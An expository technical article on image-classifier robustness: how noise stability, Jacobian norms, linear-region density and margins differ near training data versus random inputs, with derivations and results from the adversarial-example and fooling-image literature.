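# Using a classifier's robustness to generate inputs that resemble its training data

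## Classifiers, noise and inputs the classifier never saw

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Neural network image classifiers are often more stable under random noise when the input resembles their training data. Adding noise to a photograph like those the network learned from usually leaves the label unchanged, but the same noise is more likely to change the label of a picture made of random pixels. If stability goes with resemblance to the training data, a person who has the classifier but not the data might generate similar inputs by searching for stable ones. Several lines of research try to do this. Some researchers search directly under added noise. Others follow the gradients of classifiers trained to resist perturbation, steer diffusion models (image generators that turn noise into a picture by removing it in small steps), or look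 for points far from any change of label. All of these methods face the same difficulty, which is that a property that normally distinguishes natural inputs may stop doing so once an optimizer searches for it.

### A small classifier and its input space

The running example is LeNet, a small convolutional network. It is usually trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, each a 28 × 28 grid of pixels with grey values from 0 to 255. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) uses a version with an error rate of 0.94%.

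An input x is a list of 784 numbers. From it the network computes ten class scores, or logits, z₀(x) to z₉(x), one for each digit, and the label is the digit with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

Training adjusts the network's weights until the network gives the right digit a high probability on the training examples. The training distribution is the source of those examples, which here is a population of people writing digits and a procedure for scanning and cropping them.

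The ten probabilities always sum to one, so the network cannot assign an image to none of the classes. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between scores. The margin is the top score minus the next highest, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero. If the nine losing digits tie, a margin of about 11.4 gives the winner 99.99%, whatever the image looks like. A confident answer therefore means that one class scores well above the others at that point, but it does not guarantee that any training example lies nearby. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier of this kind learns p(y|X), the probability of a label given an input, but not p(X), the probability of that input occurring.

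Very few of the 256⁷⁸⁴ (about 10¹⁸⁸⁸) images the format allows resemble digits. Even if we count every image that differs from some training image by at most 10 grey levels at each pixel, fewer than one in 10⁸⁴⁶ possible images are digit-like. New handwriting would enlarge this set, but no plausible number of writers would change the exponent much. Nearly all the other images look like static. A random input, such as an image with independent random pixel values, will in practice never fall near a digit, but the classifier will still label it.

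### Where the input lies and who picks the perturbation

People often call a classifier "robust" without distinguishing between four situations. The input may lie near the data or be random, and in either case the perturbation may be random noise or the worst one of a given size.

| | Random noise | Worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| **Input near the data** | Label usually survives, even when the noise is plain to see | Label changes under a tiny perturbation |
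| **Random input** | Depends on the network and on the kind of random input | Label changes easily, often to a class of the attacker's choice |

Classifiers trained without adversarial training (training on worst-case perturbed copies of the examples) are consistently robust only to random noise near the data.

The contrast between the two columns appeared in the first report of adversarial examples, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used a numerical optimizer to approximate the smallest change that would give a correctly classified image a different label. On two small digit networks, changes averaging 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, though larger than either change, caused no errors. At 0.3, the error rates were 5% and 4.3%.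 At 1, the digits were hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%.

Geometry accounts for much of the gap. In a linear classifier the boundary between two classes is flat, and the smallest perturbation that reaches it is perpendicular to it. Only about 1/√d of the length of a random perturbation in d dimensions points towards the boundary, so random noise has to be about √d times as large to get there, or about 28 times for MNIST's 784 dimensions. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, worked through a linear example with 2,500 dimensions in which robustness to random noise is at least 15 times the adversarial robustness. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the same scaling holds for nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly. They tested it on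 LeNet and on two larger networks trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they restricted the search for a worst perturbation to random subspaces with as few as a hundredth of the dimensions, the sizes they found were on average within about 10% of the prediction.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that classifiers still do worse than people on images with Gaussian noise, and they argue that these errors and adversarial examples have a common origin. Classifiers are only partly robust to noise near the data, and this robustness looks impressive mainly in comparison with their robustness to worst-case perturbations.

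The evidence is mixed on whether classifiers give confident answers to random inputs and others far from their training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) tested a digit classifier on 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise. In 98.35% of cases the classifier gave some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that networks that compute piecewise linear functions, a very common type, almost always give confident answers far from the data. However, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions often move towards a constant as inputs get further from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess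 available without seeing the input, which for digits is roughly 10% each. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, though adversarial inputs were among the exceptions.

The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Kang and colleagues mostly used shifted versions of real data, such as rotated digits, corrupted photographs and sketches, whereas the Gaussian samples were pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues also note that models built from linear parts become more confident as inputs grow in magnitude. Claims about "random inputs" should therefore specify the network and the kind of randomness. Confidence is also different from sensitivity. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) found that trained networks were less sensitive to input changes near their training data than at random locations.

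### Three senses of "training-like"

An input can be training-like because it is one of the 60,000 training scans. It can also be a new digit that another writer might well have produced, sloppy or neat. Or it can be a typical member of a class, such as a 7 with the features that most 7s share.

An input can resemble the training data in one of these senses but not in another. A smudged 7 that could pass for a 1 may be in the training set, and other writers will produce more like it, but it is a poor example of a 7. The pixel-by-pixel average of all the 7s has the features they share, but it is a grey blur that no one would write. Which sense matters depends on the purpose. Someone worried about leaked medical scans cares whether a method recovers actual training examples, while someone who wants synthetic training data needs the full variety of plausible samples. A typical 7 may be enough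 for finding out what a network has learned about 7s.

A class score measures none of the three. It rises with the features that distinguished the class from the others in training, and an image can have many of these while lacking most of the features that define a digit.

### Climbing a class score

The obvious way to generate an image of a 7 with a digit classifier is to use gradient ascent to search for the input with the highest score for 7.

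1. Start from some image x: random pixels, a blank canvas, or the average training image with a little noise.
2. Run the network and read off z₇(x).
3. Compute the gradient of z₇ with respect to x by backpropagation. The result is 784 numbers, each the rate at which the score rises as one pixel gets brighter.
4. Replace x with x + η∇z₇(x), where η is a small step size, and clip any pixel that has left the permitted range.
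5. Repeat until the probability of 7 reaches a target such as 99.99%.

The result is usually a fooling image, which looks meaningless to people but which the classifier confidently labels a 7. Goodfellow and colleagues give a linear argument for why so little drawing is needed. Near any point, the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient w as the weights. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the score rises most when each pixel changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. Because the increase grows in proportion to n, hundreds of changes too faint to draw a stroke can add up to a large score.

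Taking the same step from a real photograph, away from its correct label, produces an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues named this step the fast gradient sign method and used it to change a classifier's label for a picture from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, without altering the picture noticeably. Random noise has no such effect on average, because its positive and negative contributions to the weighted sum cancel.

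Nothing in the loop pulls x towards digits, either. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the region a classifier assigns to a class may be far larger than the area occupied by that class's training examples, and an image deep inside the region can be far from all of them. The region is also easy to reach. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and found that a single signed gradient step from Gaussian noise reached the intended class 75.3% of the time. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks and 24.7% for airplanes. They concluded that models built from linear parts behave sensibly only on "a very thin manifold encompassing the training data".

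### Fooling images, 2015 and 2025

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had hoped for recognisable pictures. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. It keeps the best image found so far for every class, picks one at random and mutates it. If the mutant scores higher in any class, it replaces that class's best image. They ran the algorithm with two image encodings. The direct encoding stores each pixel separately and starts from random values. The indirect encoding evolves a small network that computes a colour from a pixel's coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition.

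On MNIST, both encodings reached 99.99% confidence within 200 generations, with images that looked nothing like digits. AlexNet, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, though confidence passed 99% for 45 classes. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and many of them contained a feature of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Gradient ascent from the average ImageNet picture also reached 99.99%, and most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. Penalising large pixel values made some parts recognisable but slightly lowered confidence.

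Retraining gave mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues put the fooling images into an extra class, trained a new network and evolved new images to fool it. Fifteen rounds of this did not protect the digit classifier, but one round cut the ImageNet classifier's median confidence in the evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%.

Later architectures still show the effect. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the evolutionary experiments on AlexNet, on ResNet-50 (a deeper convolutional network) and on ViT-B/16 (a transformer adapted to images). They added a simpler search of their own that starts from a black canvas, sets one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and keeps the change if the target class becomes more probable. With 50,000 queries per class, the median confidences were these:

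| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Evolved static | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| One value at a time | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The last method altered less than 4% of the canvas. Its results also show that AlexNet seemed to resist static in 2015 largely because the search budget was small. Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 arguably the state of the art, but the design dates from 2020 and they tested nothing newer. Their experiment also doesn't fully support their conclusion that retraining offers no meaningful protection, because they retrained only the final layer. Even that reduced the result for evolved static on ResNet-50 from 79.51% to 2.60%, although the one-value search, with three times the queries, still reached 99.72% on the same network.

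### Preferring answers that survive noise

All these searches look for a high score at one exact point. The remedy, robustness, is to prefer an input whose classification also survives random noise. In its simplest form, the search replaces the class score zₖ(x) with a smoothed score, the average of zₖ(x + δ) over many draws of Gaussian noise δ. Measurements by Szegedy and colleagues show that the classification of real digits easily survives noise. If a fooling image depends on a delicate arrangement of faint pixel changes, noise should disrupt it.

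Smoothing may not get rid of fooling images, because noise with zero mean leaves a weighted sum unchanged on average. To the extent that a network is locally linear, a fooling image therefore keeps its score. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network that rejected every sample of Gaussian noise they gave it, but a single gradient step starting from noise still produced images that fooled it.

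## How sensitivity near training data compares with sensitivity at random inputs

A search for noise-resistant inputs can lead towards digits only if trained networks are less sensitive near digits than elsewhere. Novak and colleagues found that they are, using two measures. The first, the Jacobian norm, is the average strength of a network's response to very small noise. The second is the number of times the network switches from one linear formula to another along a path through input space. However, the first measure also falls whenever the network is confident, and later experiments with the second have given mixed results.

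### The Jacobian norm

Let p(x) be the ten class probabilities a digit classifier computes for an image x. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the 784 pixels. Its entry Jₖⱼ is the rate at which the probability of digit k changes as pixel j gets brighter. The Jacobian norm is the square root of the sum of all 7,840 squared entries:

‖J(x)‖ = √(Σₖⱼ Jₖⱼ(x)²)

A short derivation connects this number to noise.

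1. Add noise δ to the image, with an independent Gaussian value of mean zero and variance σ² at each pixel. If σ is small, the probability of digit k changes by about Σⱼ Jₖⱼδⱼ.
2. Square this sum and take the average over the noise. The cross terms contain products δᵢδⱼ for two different pixels, which average to zero because the pixels' noise is independent. Each δⱼ² averages to σ².
3. The expected squared change in the probability of digit k is therefore σ² Σⱼ Jₖⱼ². Summing over the ten digits gives

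E‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖² ≈ σ²‖J(x)‖²

If the Jacobian norm is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, for instance, the output typically moves by about 0.01.

The worst perturbation of the same length moves the output about 9 to 28 times as far as a random one does on average. The upper limit is √784, as with the distance to a flat decision boundary. The lower limit exists because the ten probabilities sum to one, so the output can vary in at most nine independent ways. Average and worst-case sensitivity therefore rise and fall roughly together for very small changes. The linear approximation fails for larger changes because the derivatives change along the way.

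Computing the whole Jacobian takes one backward pass through the network per class. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, give an estimate that needs less computation. They take the dot product of the network's outputs with a random unit vector and compute the gradient of the result with respect to the input. The squared length of that gradient, multiplied by the number of classes, equals ‖J‖² on average. They use the Jacobian of the class scores, before softmax, and add its squared norm to the training loss as a penalty. On MNIST test images, a version of LeNet had a Jacobian norm of 32.9 and an accuracy of 98.9% without the penalty, and a norm of 1.1 and an accuracy of 99.0% with it. Since networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ about thirtyfold in sensitivity, no particular norm counts as low for every classifier, and the norm at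 one input has to be compared with the norm at other inputs to the same network.

### Counting changes of linear formula

The second measure applies to networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. A unit is off when it outputs zero and on when it passes its input through unchanged. As long as no unit switches between the two, the class scores are a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into linear regions, each with its own formula.

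Novak and colleagues identify the regions by giving each input a code with a 0 for every unit that is off and a 1 for every unit that is on. They sample points along a closed path and count the code entries that change between each pair of neighbouring points. If the points are close enough together to catch every switch, the total is the number of region boundaries the path crosses.

Crossing a region boundary changes the rate at which the scores respond to the pixels but, unlike crossing a decision boundary, usually doesn't change the label. The Jacobian norm measures the function's slope, and the number of crossings measures how often that slope changes. This count is only a rough substitute for curvature because it gives a barely noticeable change the same weight as a sharp one.

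Sensitivity and the density of region boundaries are related, so if both fall near training points, the two results are not fully independent evidence. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, derive a formula for the density of region boundaries around the data, averaged over small random shifts in the units' switching points. Each unit contributes in proportion to the length of its gradient and to the likelihood that the input lies near its switching point, so steeper units add more boundaries. Patel and Montúfar also prove that this density sets an upper limit, up to constants, on how much the function varies over the data.

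### Three paths through the space of digits

For their main comparison, Novak and colleagues used a fully connected ReLU network with 20 layers of 200 units. They trained it on MNIST 128 times, reaching 100% training accuracy, and averaged the results. They then followed three kinds of path.

- **A random ellipse.** Two vectors of independent Gaussian numbers set its axes. Every point on the path is an image of static, and the path is extremely unlikely to pass near a digit.
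- **An ellipse through three training digits of different classes.** The path starts at one digit, passes through the other two and returns. In between, it crosses blends of all three.
- **An ellipse through three training digits of the same class.** The blends here are combinations of, say, three 7s, and are more likely to resemble a 7.

Novak and colleagues blend three digits by mapping them to the corners of an equilateral triangle, drawing the circle through the corners, and mapping the circle back into image space. Halfway between two digits on this path, the image is two thirds of each, minus one third of the remaining digit. If the three digits are from different classes, the image shows two digits overlaid with a faint negative of the third.

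Both measures dropped as the path approached each training digit and rose as it moved away. Both stayed level on the random ellipses. Between the training points, the network was less stable on the path through different classes than on the one through a single class. Sensitivity therefore seems to rise as images become less digit-like, although Novak and colleagues warn that in more complex datasets, blends within a class may not stay close to the data. They call the drop in the Jacobian norm significant but don't give a ratio in the text.

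The network has no bias terms, the constants that layers usually add to their sums, so doubling every pixel value would double every class score. If the random images had been brighter or had more contrast than the digits, that alone could have changed their sensitivity. To avoid this, Novak and colleagues rescaled the digits to a length of 28, the square root of 784, and drew the random axes so that the random images would have the same expected length.

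Novak and colleagues also mapped region boundaries on a flat slice through three training digits, before and after training. After training, the boundaries were very unevenly distributed, with few near the three digits. They used a different network for this map, with 15 layers of 300 units and an activation that stops rising at 6. The map included only the boundaries from the last layer before the class scores. They had also trained this network on shifted, flipped and rotated digits, and in other experiments they found that such augmentation lowers sensitivity. The map may therefore understate how many boundaries lie near a digit in a network trained without augmentation.

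A wider survey compared whole networks instead of locations in input space. Among networks that fitted all or nearly all of their training data, those with a lower average Jacobian norm at test images also had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Crossing counts did not generally follow this pattern, because larger networks have more units that can switch. Networks trained on randomly assigned labels were more sensitive than matching networks trained on correct labels. Fitting the training examples perfectly is therefore not enough to make a network insensitive to small changes around them.

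All of these networks were fully connected, and all the data were small images. The path experiment used only MNIST. The points where sensitivity dropped were training examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether a new writer's digits would produce the same dip.

### How softmax lowers the Jacobian norm

Novak and colleagues measure the Jacobian of the probabilities, after softmax, and this makes their first measure depend on confidence. The effect is easiest to see with two classes. Let m be the difference between the two class scores. The probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient with respect to the image is

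∇p = p(1 − p)∇m

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the classes tie and shrinks towards zero as either class approaches certainty. If ∇m has the same length everywhere, the Jacobian norm still varies as follows:

| Probability of the winning class | p(1 − p) | Reduction compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 2.8 times |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 250 times |
| 0.9999 | 0.00009999 | 2,500 times |

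The formula does not depend on whether the confidence is justified. A clear 7 and an image of static would have equally small Jacobian norms if the network gave both a probability of 0.999 and their score gradients were equally long. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that softmax passes on at most half of a change in the scores. The two-class example reaches this limit at a tie, but there is no corresponding lower limit.

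The result for ten classes is similar. Novak and colleagues derive an approximation that assumes the score gradients have about the same length for every class and input, and that the losing classes share the remaining probability equally. Under this approximation, the norm is about 277 times smaller at a probability of 0.999 than at 0.5. They checked their analysis on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and found that the loss at an image, which depends only on the probability of the correct class, was closely related to the norm of that probability's gradient.

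This weakens part of the evidence from the three paths. Training pushes the probability of the correct digit towards one at every training example, so the Jacobian norm would dip there even if the class scores were equally sensitive everywhere. The dip could be large if the network was less confident on the blends and the static. It is unclear how much of the measured drop comes from softmax. The crossing counts are better evidence on this point because they depend only on which units are on, not on the probabilities.

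Errors on individual test images show the same effect. Novak and colleagues plotted the Jacobian norm against the loss for 1,000 test images from each of four datasets, using networks that had fitted their training data almost perfectly. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, as expected near a decision boundary. But some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. On these images, the network was confident in the wrong class. If it gives that class a probability of 0.999999, p(1 − p) is about 250,000 times smaller than at a tie.

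A search that minimises the Jacobian norm of the probabilities can succeed just by raising confidence, as the searches for fooling images did. Using the Jacobian of the class scores, as Hoffman and colleagues do, prevents this. It may also discard useful information, because Novak and colleagues report that the Jacobian of the scores predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities.

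### Other networks and longer training

Contrary to Novak and colleagues, Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) concluded in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* that small spheres around training points tend to contain more linear regions than spheres elsewhere. They trained networks with two or three hidden layers to tell 0s from 4s in images reduced to 6 × 6 pixels. They compared 1,000 training images, 1,000 test images and two sets of 1,000 random images. For one random set, they drew each pixel from its range in the training data, and for the other, from the full grey scale.

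The method gives only an upper bound of 2ᶜ on the number of regions in the sphere, where C is the number of units that might switch somewhere inside it. Brightness may also have affected the result. Images with pixels drawn from the full grey scale are much brighter than scans of digits, and larger pixel values tend to push units further from their switching points. A sphere of fixed size around a bright image would then contain fewer boundaries for reasons unrelated to training.

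Training length is another possible explanation, since Zhu and colleagues stopped after 20 passes through the data. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, trained for much longer and tracked region density at training, test and random points. "Grokking" is improvement that arrives long after training error reaches zero. To estimate density, they placed a small neighbourhood around each point, usually spanning 25 random directions, and counted the units whose switching surface cut through it.

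The density usually fell at first. It then rose around the data until the network had fitted its training set, and later fell again. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the density rose sharply during the middle phase at training points but not at test or random points. A measurement taken during that phase could well support Zhu and colleagues, and one taken much later could support Novak and colleagues. Patel and Montúfar report reproducing the late drop near the data.

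However, the late drop in density did not cleanly separate digits from random inputs, because density also fell at random points in the fully connected digit networks. Humayun and colleagues mapped slices through the input space and found that region boundaries had gathered around the decision boundary. In one network, two windows near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two windows of the same size further away contained 33,273 and 32,018. Low density may therefore indicate distance from the decision boundary more than closeness to the data. A random input far from the decision boundary could have as low a density around it as a real digit.

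Humayun and colleagues also studied convolutional networks trained on small colour photographs. Density was almost the same at training and test points throughout training, which suggests that the late drop in density occurs around plausible new images as well as memorised ones. But these networks did not use batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the values in each layer using statistics from the current batch of images. With it, density around the data was higher and the late drop was weaker. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation, trained on the full ImageNet dataset, density at test images kept rising for as long as they measured it. They did not test random inputs in that experiment, so density there could still differ from density near the data. But one cannot assume that Novak's findings hold for the many convolutional networks that use batch normalisation.

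There is less evidence on transformers. Humayun and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's text, then measured region density on planes through three training samples in its embedding space, where the model represents characters as vectors. After 197 training steps, density was very high near the samples. After 372,759 steps, the regions were concentrated away from them, especially in the deeper layers. This resembles the digit results, but the task is text prediction, and the experiment compares training samples only with other points on those planes.

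*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) used Jacobian norms to put a lower bound on a network's greatest sensitivity, measuring them at 50,000 ImageNet photographs for vision transformers and 200,000 photographs for a ResNet50. This bound reflects only the most sensitive photographs, so it doesn't show how an average photograph compares with random noise. No published study appears to make that comparison for a vision transformer or a recent large convolutional network.

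The newest region counts again come from small grey images. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) followed Novak's approach and counted regions in slices through images of a 0, a 1 and a 2. A network trained on labelled digits had 12,817 regions in its slice, with 88.0% accuracy. The same architecture trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of an image, had 4,297 regions, with 83.5% accuracy. On pictures of clothing, the counts were 78,178 with labels and 8,080 with SimCLR. Region counts, like Jacobian norms, depend heavily on how the network was trained, so only comparisons within one network are informative.

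### From sensitivity to changes of label

None of these measurements records how often noise changes a label, which also depends on the margin. Suppose that near an image the margin m between the top two classes changes linearly, with gradient g. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ then changes the margin by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ‖g‖. The label flips when this change takes the margin below zero, which happens with probability

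P(flip) ≈ Φ(−m / (σ‖g‖))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take a gradient of length 10 and noise with σ = 0.3. If the margin is 6.9, which in a two-class problem corresponds to a confidence of 99.9%, the label flips about 1% of the time. If the margin is 1, it flips about 37% of the time, although the scores are exactly as sensitive as before. A random input could have a steep gradient and still keep its label because its margin is large.

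A simple, direct test would be to add noise many times to random images and to real ones, at the same noise level, and compare how often the classifier's label changes. No published study appears to have reported this. The claim that random inputs change label more readily therefore rests on indirect evidence from Jacobian norms and region counts, mostly in small networks.

The closest experiment compares real images with adversarial ones. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) took 125 adversarial images and their correctly classified originals for each of three classifiers, including OverFeat, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and another convolutional network trained on MNIST. They added noise to each image 100 times at each of several strengths, with variances from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial distortion, and recorded the new labels.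 The originals were much more stable, but moving all the adversarial images out of the wrong class still took noise considerably stronger than the original distortion, especially on ImageNet. Stability also varied widely between images, which the averages don't show. In almost every ImageNet case, noise as strong as the distortion either left the label unchanged in all 100 trials or changed it in all of them.

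## Why the difference arises, and when it does not

In a linear classifier, the scores change at the same rate everywhere, so any difference in stability under noise must come from the margin. Noise still changes the label much more often at random inputs than at training points, because training produces large margins there, while random inputs get large margins only by chance. The difference shrinks or reverses when the random inputs have large values or the noise is strong. Deep networks may have further mechanisms, but the evidence for them is weaker.

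### A linear example

Suppose a two-class classifier computes w·x, where the weight vector w has length 1, and chooses the first class if the result is positive and the second if it is negative. The margin, |w·x|, then equals the distance from x to the decision boundary.

Suppose a training point has a margin of 3 and we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each coordinate. For a linear classifier, the flip probability is exactly Φ(−m/(σ‖g‖)), which here is Φ(−3/s). For s = 1 this is 0.13%, or about one draw in 740.

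If the coordinates of a random input x are independent standard normal numbers, then a = w·x is also a standard normal number, because w has length 1. The average flip rate follows in four steps.

1. Write the effect of the noise as sb, where b is another standard normal number, independent of a. The label flips if a and a + sb have opposite signs.
2. Plot (a, b) as a point in a plane. Since a and b are independent standard normals, every direction from the origin is equally likely.
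3. If a is positive, a flip requires b < −a/s. The points that satisfy this fill a wedge with angle arctan(s).
4. Negative values of a give a second wedge of the same size. Together the wedges take up 2 arctan(s) of the full angle 2π, so the flip rate is arctan(s)/π.

For s = 1, each wedge is 45 degrees wide, and the flip rate is 25%. If the random inputs are ten times larger, a is ten times larger too, which has the same effect as dividing the noise by ten. The flip rate then falls to arctan(0.1)/π, or about 3%.

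| Noise per coordinate (s) | Training point with margin 3 | Random inputs | Random inputs ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.0001% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 25% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 39.8% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 46.8% | 25% |

With noise of 3 or more, the large random inputs are more stable on average than the training point. Individual inputs vary widely around these averages. About 1 in 370 ordinary random inputs has a margin of at least 3, compared with 76% of the large ones. Most of the flips among the large inputs come from the minority near the boundary.

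This calculation does not depend on what the training point looks like, so the training examples could even be static. Suppose n random inputs in d dimensions are labelled by coin toss, and w is the shortest vector that scores every example +1 or −1 to match its label. When n is well below d, the squared length of w averages n/(d − n − 1). Rescaling w to length 1 gives every example a margin of about √((d − n − 1)/n). For 32 × 32 colour images, which have 3,072 values, 307 images of static can all have a margin of 3. The classifier would then flip its label 0.13% of the time on those images and 25% of the time on new static from the same source. When the labels follow a real pattern, new examples that share the pattern also tend to get large margins, but a large margin can just as well reflect memorisation.

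### Why random noise is weaker than the worst perturbation

Random noise has to be about √d times as long as the worst perturbation to reach a flat boundary, or about 55 times for a 32 × 32 colour image. At the training point, the worst perturbation has length 3. Noise with s = 1 has length about 55, 18 times as long, but flips the label only once in 740 draws.

Fawzi and colleagues also analysed perturbations that are partly random. An adversary receives a random subspace with m of the d dimensions and picks the shortest perturbation within it that changes the classification. Its length is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary, so an adversary with a hundredth of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times the minimum length. For a linear classifier and subspaces of 250 or more dimensions, their bounds lie within about 15% of this value. For a single random direction, the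 same formulas only place the required length between roughly 0.3√d and 33√d times the distance to the boundary, since a random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary.

For nonlinear classifiers, the proof requires the boundary to be nearly flat. To measure the curvature of the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary at a given point without crossing it, and repeat this for every boundary point. The curvature is one divided by the smallest ball's radius. If r is the distance from the input to the boundary, that radius must be at least 5c(d/m)r, where c is a constant no smaller than 1.

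The condition becomes stricter as d grows because random noise has to travel about √d·r in total, nearly all of it sideways, to move a distance r towards the boundary. Over a sideways distance t, a surface with radius of curvature R departs from a flat one by about t²/2R, so here the departure is about dr²/2R. If R is 5dr, this is a tenth of r and hardly matters. A 32 × 32 colour image has d = 3,072, so for pure noise R has to be more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary to keep the departure that small.

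Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks. In these slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except where those of different pairs of classes met. The curvature of the slices satisfies the condition for subspaces with about a thousandth of the dimensions. Pure noise on an ImageNet photograph corresponds to about one dimension in 150,000, for which the condition is far stricter. Their table of measurements also goes no lower than a hundredth of the dimensions. For pure noise they give one example, in which clearly visible noise made a network label a cauliflower as an artichoke.

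Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, studied how strong pure noise must be to change the label with a given probability. They report that their estimates were accurate for deep image classifiers. Their flatness condition requires the boundary to stay between two parallel planes around the boundary point closest to the input, as far out as the noise reaches. This condition is also easier to apply to ReLU networks, whose boundaries have creases.

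The formula for Gaussian noise also covers noise whose coordinates are correlated. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, the noise must be about ‖w‖/‖√Σw‖ times as long as the worst perturbation to change the classifier's decision. For independent noise of equal strength in every coordinate, this factor is √d. If all the noise lies along w, the factor is 1, so the noise is about as damaging as the worst perturbation. If a classifier relies on broad patches of light and dark, blotchy noise can therefore harm it much more than independent noise of the same length.

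### How flat-boundary predictions compare with measured flips

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, bound the probability that random noise crosses a flat boundary. If the noise comes uniformly from a ball whose radius is q times the distance to the boundary, the probability is at most

½(1 − 1/q²)^(d/2)

In 3,072 dimensions with q = 10, the bound on this probability is about one in ten million. With q = 55, it is about 30%, which agrees with the √d rule. The probability falls exponentially with the dimension only if q stays fixed.

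To test this, Sutton and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They found adversarial perturbations for about 90% of the test images. They then gave each of these images 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of the size of that image's adversarial perturbation. When the radius was five times that size, at least one of the 2,000 changed the network's label for 2.6% of the images. At ten times, the figure was 40.6%. Both figures are medians over several pairs of classes. For two large pretrained networks tested on ImageNet photographs, the figures at ten times were 2.5% and 1.4%.

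These figures show that random noise is much weaker than adversarial noise, especially since an image counted if even one of 2,000 draws flipped it. But they are much higher than the flat-boundary formula predicts. For CIFAR-10, with random noise ten times as large as the adversarial noise, 2,000 draws should flip at most about 0.02% of the images. One likely reason is that the attack searched along a single gradient direction for each image, so it may have overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the boundary were half as far away, the formula would allow about one flip per hundred draws. The boundaries may also bend towards the images in some directions. The theory is better at predicting roughly how strong noise must be to flip an image than at predicting how often it will do so.

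Sutton and colleagues extend their analysis to uneven boundaries by limiting the boundary's slope instead of its curvature. The boundary must be a surface over a flat plane, but it can have small, sharp ripples if they stay within the slope limit. The bound is useful only if the slope multiplied by the length of the noise is less than the distance to the boundary.

They also describe a case in which noise remains effective in any number of dimensions. Two classes fill the two halves of a ball of radius 1, and the decision boundary is the flat face between them. When the dimension d is large, almost all of each half's volume lies within a distance of order 1/√d of this face. Noise of length δ moves a point towards or away from the face by about δ/√d, a comparable distance. The flip rate therefore approaches a constant, arctan(δ)/π, as d grows. This is the same formula as for random inputs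 in the linear example, because the position of the point and the effect of the noise are again both Gaussian. If a gap of fixed width separates the two halves, the flip rate falls exponentially with d.

The static in the linear example is like the data in the model without a gap. An image of static has a length of about 55, but its distance from the boundary is usually less than 1.

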